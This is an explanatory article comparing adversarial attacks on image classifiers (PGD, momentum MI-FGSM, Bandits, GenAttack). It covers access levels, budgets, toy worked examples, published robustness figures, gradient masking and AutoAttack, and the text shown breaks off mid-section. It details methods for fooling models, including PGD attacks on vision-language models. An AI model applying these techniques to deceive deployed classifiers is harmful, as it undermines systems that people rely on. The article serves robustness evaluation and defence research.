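# How PGD, momentum, genetic and bandit attacks on image classifiers differ in access and strength

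## The attack problem and what each attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration. Researchers have studied adversarial examples most closely in image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign".

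Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the slope of the model's error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the strongest attack of its kind. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM, or MIM), from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), keeps a running sum of past slopes, which helps the altered image fool models the attacker has not accessed. Bandits, from *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), estimates the slope from the scores a model returns. GenAttack, from the paper of the same name (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), evolves a population of altered images without using a slope.

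All four attacks address nearly the same mathematical problem. They differ mostly in what the attacker must have or which queries the attacker must be able to make.

### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Inception v3, a network used in many attack experiments, takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. It computes one raw value, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

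The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is, given the true class. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

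The input gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. An attacker can use it to decide which way to change each value. Anyone who has the weights can compute the whole list with one backward pass through the network, using the same backpropagation method that trains it. Much of the difference between the four attacks arises because an attacker who sees only outputs can't do this.

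With x for the original image, y for its true class, δ for the change and L for the loss, the problem reads:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The first condition limits the change to the image to at most epsilon, the perturbation budget. The second keeps every pixel value within the valid range. Papers often leave the second condition out of the formula, but an attack's code has to enforce it or the result is no longer a valid image.

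An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, so the attacker lowers the loss for that class (or raises its probability). This is strictly harder, because an image classified as some other wrong class counts as a failure. In both versions, the loss only guides the search, and the predicted label determines success.

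### Budgets

Most papers measure the change in one of two ways. An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel value may change, and all of them may change by that much at once. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

L-infinity and L2 budgets are not directly comparable. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 on Inception v3 permits a change with an L2 length of up to about 26 (0.05 times the square root of 268,203). Pixel scales also differ. The budget of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed 0.3. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues point out that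 an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

Real attackers don't have to respect either norm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these budgets a highly limited picture of real threats but defend their use, arguing that a model that fails under such a tight, well-defined rule will almost certainly fail under looser ones. That seems right, but passing the test is little evidence that a model can withstand rotated images or stickers on road signs.

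### Counting successes and queries

The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal within the budget. Experimenters usually start from images that the model classifies correctly, because the others need no attack.

Defenders measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD. It classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, so the attack caused errors on a little under half of the images the network had classified correctly. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy within a budget, because nobody can usually compute the worst case and a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

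A query consists of submitting one image to the target model and receiving its output. Bandits uses two queries for each update of its gradient estimate, and GenAttack uses one for each new candidate image.

Average query counts can mislead because they usually cover only successful attacks, so the hard images an attack fails on don't count toward its average. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in their Bandits paper, from untargeted L-infinity attacks on Inception v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries. Natural evolution strategies (NES), an older method that averages score changes along random directions, needed 1,735 queries on average, and a basic version of Bandits needed 1,781. But NES failed on 22.2% of the images, while the Bandits version failed on 11.6%. On the images that NES solved, the Bandits version needed an average of only 1,214 queries.

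### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the target's architecture and weights, so they can compute its input gradient at any image as often as they like.

In a transfer attack, the attacker has only a surrogate, which is a different model from the target, and has no contact with the target during the search. They attack the surrogate and then submit the finished image to the target, hoping that the target misclassifies it too.

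With score-based black-box access, the attacker can submit images and read back class probabilities or a loss value, but can't see inside the model. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Some services fall between these two and return scores for a few top classes.

How much does each loss of feedback cost? Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, held the classifier (Inception v3), the targeted goal and the budget (0.05, L-infinity) fixed and varied only what came back, adapting their attack to each case:

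| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The success rate in the last row is less precise because it was measured on 100 images, while the other rows used 1,000. The jump in queries is far too large for the smaller sample to matter. The paper quotes a commercial price of at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, attacking one image costs about $22 in the first row and about $6,500 in the last.

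An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute any score or label available to a black-box attacker. This is why Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. This ordering holds for attackers with unlimited skill, but a particular gradient-based attack won't necessarily beat a particular score-based one on every model.

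Papers use the names for these levels inconsistently. Dong and colleagues use "black-box" for transfer without any queries, while the two papers led by Ilyas use it for query access. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), calls query-based attacks "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for transfer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights as its example of "gray-box". A "black-box success rate" therefore means very little unless one knows which definition the experimenters used.

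### Where the four attacks stand

| Attack | What the attacker must hold | What the target must return during the search | Queries to the target | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, run on the target | The target's weights | Nothing further; the attacker runs the model | None in the usual sense; one gradient computation per step | Computed |
| MI-FGSM, transferred | A surrogate with its weights | Nothing | None | Borrowed from the surrogate |
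| Bandits | The image and its true class | A loss value, or the probability of the true class | 1,117 on average | Estimated |
| GenAttack | The image and a chosen wrong class | Class probabilities | 11,081 at the median | Unused |

The two query counts come from the attacks' own papers. Both are for L-infinity attacks on Inception v3, but they were measured differently, so their ratio doesn't show how much more efficient one attack is. The Bandits figure, for the full version of the method, is a mean for untargeted attacks capped at 10,000 queries, while the GenAttack figure is a median for targeted attacks capped at a million. On CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 804 queries for targeted attacks with GenAttack, so image size also matters a great deal.

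The transfer attacker in the second row of the table sends the target no queries but needs a surrogate that resembles it, which usually means one trained on similar data. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and found that the most explored setting gives the attacker data from the same distribution as the target's training set, or ready-made models trained on such data. They note that success can drop significantly without that overlap.

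The first two rows describe common uses of PGD and MI-FGSM, and the uses could be swapped. Both algorithms are white-box on the model whose gradient they compute, and become black-box attacks only when someone uses the finished image against another model. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 7 steps with the same budget of 8 and changed only the network that supplied the gradient. Robust accuracy was 50.0% with gradients from the defended network itself, 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on natural images. Accuracy on unmodified images was 87.3%. MI-FGSM also weakens when transferred to another model. Images that Dong and colleagues computed on Inception v3 fooled that network every time, but fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time.

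PGD can also run without access to the model's weights. In their work on limited information, Ilyas and colleagues kept the PGD step but used a gradient estimated by NES from the model's scores. So "PGD" refers to a rule for moving through the space of images, whatever the source of the gradient. Someone who has the weights can also run Bandits or GenAttack. This wastes information, though it can be a useful check on whether the model's gradients are misleading.

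BanditAttack, which many lists present as a separate method, is an implementation of Bandits in AdverTorch, the attack toolbox that Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) describe in *advertorch v0.1*. The source file, Royal Bank of Canada's *bandits.py*, identifies the class as an implementation of *Prior Convictions*. The code carries a gradient estimate from step to step, but unlike the strongest version in *Prior Convictions*, it does not treat neighbouring pixels as a block. By default it runs 40 steps with two loss evaluations each, or 80 queries per image, whereas the full method needed an average of 1,117 in the paper. A benchmark that runs BanditAttack with its default settings is therefore testing a much weaker attack than the one Ilyas and colleagues published.

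### A classifier with three pixels

A toy target makes it possible to follow each search by hand. Take an image of three pixels and a classifier with two classes. The attacker changes the pixels by d1, d2 and d3, each by at most 0.10 up or down, which is an L-infinity budget of 0.10. The pixels start far enough from black and white that the valid range never gets in the way. The classifier's output is m, the log-odds of the true class (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other class):

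m = 0.8 − 5·d1 + 2·d2 + 40·d2·d3

With no change, m is 0.8, which gives the true class a probability of about 0.69 and a cross-entropy loss of about 0.37. The attack succeeds when m falls below 0, because the other class is then more probable. Raising the loss is equivalent to lowering m here, and with only two classes, the targeted and untargeted goals are the same. The last term makes the classifier non-linear, so the effect of changing the second pixel depends on how the attacker has changed the third, and vice versa.

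A white-box attacker has this formula and can differentiate it at any point. A transfer attacker has a different formula that resembles it to an unknown degree. A score-based attacker chooses three numbers, submits them and gets back m or the probability computed from it. A label-only attacker learns only whether m is above or below zero.

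## PGD: following the model's own gradient

### A single step along the sign

The cheapest way to use the input gradient is to take one step of the largest allowed size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L(x, y) is the input gradient, and the sign function replaces each slope in it with +1, −1 or 0. The attacker adds epsilon to each pixel value with a positive slope and subtracts it from each one with a negative slope.

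Throwing away the sizes of the slopes looks wasteful, but under an L-infinity budget it is the best choice. Write g for the gradient and v for a small change to the image. The loss then rises by approximately

g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to epsilon, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately by moving its pixel value the full epsilon in the direction of the slope, even if the slope is tiny. The total gain is then epsilon times the sum of the absolute slopes.

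That sum has one term per pixel value, or 268,203 terms for Inception v3. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model, the effect on the output can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than epsilon.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, because the loss depends on a weighted sum of the pixels and its slopes keep the same signs everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with a budget of 0.25. FGSM is only an approximation for neural networks, which are not linear, but it still made a small network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits at the same budget.

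Under an L2 budget, all pixels share one allowance, so changing a pixel with a small slope leaves less for pixels where a change would have more effect. The best step is therefore proportional to the gradient: v = ε · g / ‖g‖₂. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, covers both cases with one rule, which is to choose the step of the permitted size that has the largest dot product with the gradient.

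The classifier with three pixels shows how a single gradient step can fail. Its output is m = 0.8 − 5·d1 + 2·d2 + 40·d2·d3, and the attacker wants m below zero. At the unmodified image, the slopes of m are −5, 2 and 0. FGSM with a budget of 0.10 therefore changes the pixels by (0.10, −0.10, 0), which gives m = 0.1, so the attack fails. (An L2 step of length 0.10 also fails, with changes of roughly (0.093, −0.037, 0) and m = 0.26.) The third pixel's slope is zero at the start because its effect depends on the second pixel, which the attacker hasn't yet changed, so an attacker who computes the gradient only once can't tell that the third pixel is useful.

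### Many small steps, with projection

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, though most later work calls it I-FGSM. At every step, they moved each pixel value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and clipped the result to stay within the budget ε. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or 10 for a budget of 8.

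Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at a budget of 2, but increasing the budget hardly strengthened the attack until about 32. The iterated version produced more misclassifications at every budget below 48. They attribute this to FGSM adding full-strength noise to the image, while the iterated method finds finer changes that leave the picture recognisable.

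PGD follows the same recipe with a more general description. For an L-infinity budget, each update is

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity, the projection clips each pixel change separately: with a budget of 0.10, a change of 0.15 becomes 0.10 and a change of 0.03 stays as it is. The code also clips x + δ to the valid pixel range. Projection allows the search to continue after some pixels have used up their allowance. Those pixels stay at the limit while the others keep moving.

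For an L2 budget, both parts change:

δ ← Π(δ + α · ∇L(x + δ, y) / ‖∇L(x + δ, y)‖₂)

If the new δ is longer than epsilon, the projection multiplies all of it by ε/‖δ‖₂. This shortens the change without altering its direction.

On the toy classifier, PGD from zero with a step size of 0.05 goes like this:

| Step | Changes to the three pixels | m |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.05, −0.05, 0) | 0.45 |
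| 2 | (0.10, −0.10, 0.05) | −0.10 |
| 3 | (0.10, −0.10, 0.10) | −0.30 |

After the first step, the second pixel is at −0.05, so the third pixel now has a slope of 40 × (−0.05) = −2, and the attacker raises it. The attack succeeds at step 2. At step 3, the update would move the first two pixels to 0.15 and −0.15, and the projection clips them back to the limit. Later steps change nothing because they would push every pixel past the limit.

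I-FGSM starts from the original image, while Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. Many evaluations repeat the whole run from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Some papers also use "PGD" for runs that start from the original image.

The toy classifier shows why restarts can help. If the random start is (0, 0.06, −0.08), the attacker follows the slopes there and raises the second pixel and lowers the third, the opposite of the combination that works. Two steps later the search is at (0.10, 0.10, −0.10), where m is 0.1. Every slope there points out of the box, so the run is stuck at a local maximum of the loss. The attack fails even though a successful change exists within the budget, and another start would probably find it.

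### Are some local maxima much better than others?

Listing every local maximum of the loss is possible for three pixels but not for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues sampled them. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for a given image fell in a narrow range, without outliers. This held for normally trained networks and for networks trained against PGD, which had much lower losses.

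The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. So an image has a great many separate adversarial versions, and PGD finds ones of about equal quality from almost any starting point. The unlucky start in the toy example, with one good corner and one bad, is apparently not typical of these networks.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the first derivatives (gradients) of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack, including those not yet invented. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, and claimed only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. A hundred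 thousand failures to find such a point are decent evidence for that claim on the images they tested, but little evidence about networks built very differently from theirs.

### Training against the attack

The conjecture matters because Mądry and colleagues wanted to use PGD for defence. They wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

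where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack problem. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst allowed version of each image. Adversarial training alternates between them: for each batch of images, run the attack, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. If the loss is smooth enough and the attack finds the exact worst case, the gradient with respect to the weights at that point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, because common layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. For these networks, Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

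The choice of inner attack was very important. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM images, and the error rate of their MNIST network on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, a network can learn just the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, and their FGSM-trained networks showed no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD worked, but it took more computation. With seven attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10, it needs about eight backward passes where ordinary training needs one. The network also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

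### How strong PGD proved

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly. With a budget of 0.3, more computation steadily uncovered more errors:

| White-box attack on the MNIST network | Gradient computations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
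| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Fifty times the computation lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. That is a modest drop, but it raises the error rate on the test digits from 6.8% to 10.7%. Longer runs may help partly because they let pixels move further. With a step size of 0.01, a pixel that starts at −0.3, one end of its range, needs 60 steps to reach the other end, so a 40-step run can't get it there. These results are also slightly at odds with the tight clustering of the losses, but when a loss is close to the point where the label changes, even a small difference between local maxima can decide whether the attack succeeds.

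CIFAR-10 was much harder to defend. The adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that other settings did not reduce accuracy significantly further. An ordinary network has almost no resistance. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255, and the median image took three steps to be misclassified.

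All of these figures assume that the attacker has the target's own gradient. On the CIFAR-10 network, 7-step PGD is weaker with a borrowed gradient, and setting FGSM beside it brings out a further pattern:

| Network that supplied the gradient | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The defended network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| An independently trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% |
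| A copy trained only on natural images | 85.6% | 86.0% |

The extra steps helped less as the surrogate became less similar to the target. They gained 6.1 percentage points on the defended network and 2.8 on the close copy, but on the naturally trained copy PGD did marginally worse than a single step. An attacker who optimises hard against one model may be exploiting features that the target doesn't share.

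### Two ways in which PGD fails

Croce and Hein (2020) ran the most thorough test of PGD as a measure of robustness in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They collected dozens of published defences, most of which had claimed robustness on the basis of PGD or a weaker attack, and looked for reasons those claims might be too high. Two reasons they identified were PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

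A fixed step can be too small to use the whole budget, since steps that add up to less than epsilon can't get from the original image to the edge of the box. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for tabular cybersecurity data, found PGD to be weaker than FGSM in one such case. The conventional step size of 0.01 gave the weakest attack of those tested, and PGD overtook FGSM only at 0.05 and above.

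PGD can also fail to converge if its fixed step is too large. On the toy classifier, suppose PGD starts at (0, 0.02, −0.02) with the same step size of 0.05 as before. The first pixel reaches its limit in two steps, and the search then alternates forever between (0.10, 0.02, −0.02) and (0.10, −0.03, −0.07). At both points m is 0.324, so the attack fails however long it runs. If the attacker halves the step to 0.025 at either point, m falls below zero on the fifth smaller step.

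Doldo and colleagues found that cycles like this are common in real networks, mostly on the edge of the box. They explain that the loss may be highest at a point just outside the box, so a step of fixed length keeps jumping from one side of it to the other. PGD is deterministic after its starting point, so a run that returns to an earlier image will repeat itself and can't succeed. They therefore stop each run at the first repeated image, which cuts the number of steps by up to 96%, depending on the model, without changing the measured robust accuracy. This reduction matters because the usual recommendation for a careful evaluation is at least 1,000 steps per image.

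The trouble with cross-entropy is numerical. Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

where z denotes the logits and p the probabilities. If the network is extremely confident in the true class, p_y is almost 1 and every other p_i is almost 0, so every term almost vanishes. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter, because the sign function ignores size. But a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD stops moving.

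A defender can cause this without making the classifier any more robust. If the defender multiplies the toy classifier's output by 1,000, the log-odds at the unmodified image become 800 and the computed probability of the wrong class rounds to zero. PGD on the cross-entropy loss then stays at its starting point. Every image keeps its label, and the change (0.10, −0.10, 0.10) still fools the classifier. This is a simple form of gradient masking, where the gradient is useless although adversarial images exist nearby.

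Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the same attack far more effective.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's repair, Auto-PGD, leaves the attacker only the number of steps to choose. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the box, and adds some momentum from the previous update. It can halve the step size only at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not reduced at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best image found so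 far, so the search moves from exploring the whole box to refining the best candidate.

To replace cross-entropy, they designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator measures how far the true class's logit is above the highest other logit. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same and the trick described above no longer works.

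Croce and Hein found that changing the loss strengthened PGD more, on average, than changing the step rule. They ran the attacks on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, with 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, and Auto-PGD left 54.0%. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.5% and 48.5%. Some defences failed far more badly than these averages suggest. For example, a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues retained 89.5% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% against a targeted version with the DLR loss.

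AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based method that needs no gradient. Croce and Hein ran this combination on 49 deterministic defences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

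The one exception favours PGD. Qin and colleagues had reported 52.81% robust accuracy for their own CIFAR-10 network, using a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and AutoAttack gave 52.84% with much less computation. PGD can be a very strong attack when the person running it wants to break the model. Many of the inflated claims seem to have come from short runs, poorly chosen steps or an unsuitable loss.

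The conjecture has held up rather well on the networks of Mądry and colleagues. For the released CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein list a published robust accuracy of 47.0% and measured 44.0% with AutoAttack. On the MNIST network, the figure fell from 89.6% to 88.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from Square Attack, which is not a first-order method. A few points of difference after three years of work on better attacks is close to what the conjecture predicts. But it has failed as a general rule about classifiers, because the DLR version of Auto-PGD, which uses only input gradients, broke defences on which PGD with cross-entropy found almost no adversarial examples. Withstanding PGD is good evidence of robustness when a network gives informative gradients, but a defender can't assume that a new design does.

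Researchers disagree somewhat over how much the newer attacks add. Doldo and colleagues report that Auto-PGD often performs about as well as fixed-step PGD, or worse, and that PGD on ImageNet typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, obtains from its ensemble of attacks. Croce and Hein found a wider gap on the ImageNet network they tested under L-infinity, where Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 31.0% robust accuracy and the full AutoAttack left 27.6%. But they used 100 steps, while Doldo and colleagues allow for thousands. The models also differed. RobustBench mostly lists networks that have already withstood a strong attack, while many of the defences in Croce and Hein's 2020 study had not, and plain PGD is least reliable on such defences.

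### PGD in evaluations of 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has largely replaced PGD as the source of the main robustness figure that papers report. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes accuracy under AutoAttack as the main metric robustness benchmarks use to compare models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images at several L-infinity budgets, citing its fixed settings and variety of attacks. AutoAttack includes both versions of Auto-PGD, so it still uses PGD's basic update.

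Plain PGD remains a common baseline. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still calls PGD with random restarts the standard reference attack for L-infinity robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a typical small study, Durgule (2026) used PGD with 20 steps and three restarts to attack networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91.6% to zero. A network trained against PGD at a budget of 0.1 kept 73.0% accuracy at that budget but only 8.4% at 0.2, while one trained at 0.2 kept 68.2% at 0.2. Robustness to PGD at one budget may therefore disappear quickly at larger budgets.

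Durgule also recorded the loss at every step, found that the two defended networks had very similar curves, and concluded that such curves don't measure robustness. However, the curves shown are from a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were also close (73.0% and 75.3%). The large gap between them appears only at 0.2, so the similarity of the curves is less surprising than Durgule suggests.

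Researchers also use PGD on models that answer questions about images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on the image input of two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on unmodified images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at larger budgets. PGD adapts easily to such models because it needs only a loss that is differentiable with respect to the pixels. The DLR loss, by contrast, compares the logits of a fixed list of classes, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

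## Momentum: making a borrowed gradient work on another model

An attacker who has only a surrogate model relies on transferability. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the property that examples made to fool one model can also fool others. Dong and colleagues attribute it to models learning similar decision boundaries around an image. The boundaries aren't identical, so only part of what the attacker learns from the surrogate's gradient holds for the target.

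A variant of the toy classifier shows the danger. Suppose the attacker can't see the original and attacks a surrogate that differs only in the sign of its last term:

m = 0.8 − 5·d1 + 2·d2 − 40·d2·d3

FGSM makes the same changes as before, (0.10, −0.10, 0), and m is 0.1 on both models. I-FGSM's extra steps also change the third feature, the only one on which the two models disagree, giving (0.10, −0.10, −0.10). This lowers m to −0.3 on the surrogate, so the attack works there, but raises m to 0.5 on the target. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate, by analogy with a model that learns the quirks of its training data. MI-FGSM is meant to keep the strength of an iterated attack while overfitting less.

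### The running sum

MI-FGSM starts from the original image with a running sum g of zero and takes T steps. At each step, the attacker computes the surrogate's input gradient at the current image and updates the sum:

g ← μ·g + ∇L(x, y) / ‖∇L(x, y)‖₁

The attacker then moves the image along the sign of the sum:

x ← x + (ε/T) · sign(g)

The L1 norm in the first line is the sum of the absolute slopes. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the size of the gradient varies a lot from step to step, and a single large gradient could otherwise dominate the running sum. They note that any other norm would also work. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose influence: a gradient from k steps ago has a weight of μ to the power k. With a decay of 0, the running sum contains only the current gradient and the attack is I-FGSM. With a decay of 1, all the normalised gradients so far have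 equal weight.

In the second line, T steps of size ε/T add up to at most ε, so the perturbation stays within the budget without projection.

Take one pixel value whose normalised gradients over four steps are +0.5, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3, and let the decay be 1:

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves the pixel | Running sum | MI-FGSM moves the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | up | 0.5 | up |
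| 2 | +0.4 | up | 0.9 | up |
| 3 | −0.2 | down | 0.7 | up |
| 4 | +0.3 | up | 1.0 | up |

I-FGSM ends two steps up and MI-FGSM four steps up. In a run of four steps, that is half the budget for I-FGSM and all of it for MI-FGSM. (In a real attack the fourth gradients would differ, because the two images differ after step 3.)

Momentum can also break a cycle. On the original toy classifier, PGD from (0, 0.02, −0.02) with a step size of 0.05 alternated forever between two points. It turns back because the slopes of the second and third pixels both reverse after the first step. With momentum, the running sum for the second pixel is still negative at that point, so the attacker keeps lowering that pixel and only the third changes direction. With the same start and step size, m falls to −0.02 at the third step.

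But the transfer attack above would still have failed with momentum. The surrogate's slope on the third pixel never changes sign after it first appears, so an attacker following the running sum reaches the same wrong corner as with I-FGSM. Momentum suppresses slopes that keep reversing, so it helps with transfer only if those tend to be the slopes on which models disagree. We can't tell from toy examples whether they are.

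### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Dong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, that all their networks classified correctly. They used an L-infinity budget of 16/255, 10 steps and a decay of 1. Images that they made on Inception v3 had these success rates on it and on three other networks:

| Attack on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
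|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The pattern was similar when each of the other three networks was the surrogate. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in 10 of the 12 surrogate-target pairs, and MI-FGSM beat both in all 12, usually with more than twice the success rate of I-FGSM. The choice of surrogate also made a large difference. Inception v3 misclassified 69.8% of the MI-FGSM images made on Inception-ResNet v2 and 53.6% of those made on ResNet-152.

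A separate group, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), obtained similar results with nearly the same set-up and also tested PGD in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*. For images made on Inception v3, the success rates on Inception v4 were 32.1% for FGSM, 27.5% for I-FGSM, 18.9% for PGD and 54.3% for MI-FGSM. PGD transferred worse than I-FGSM in all 12 pairs of ordinary networks, probably because its random start puts many pixels on the wrong side of their original value, and ten small steps can't take them all the way to the limit.

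Dong and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both the same as FGSM. As the number of steps increased to 10, the transfer success of I-FGSM gradually fell, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. They also tried decay factors from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, and transfer success rose to a peak near 1 and then fell. Above 1, the oldest gradients count most, so the attack increasingly follows gradients from images it has moved far away from. Transfer success grew roughly in line with the budget for all three attacks, but it grew fastest for MI-FGSM, so an attacker using MI-FGSM can reach a given success rate with a smaller budget.

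### Attacking several surrogates at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to exploit something they share, and so to fool another one. To attack K surrogates together, Dong and colleagues fuse their logits:

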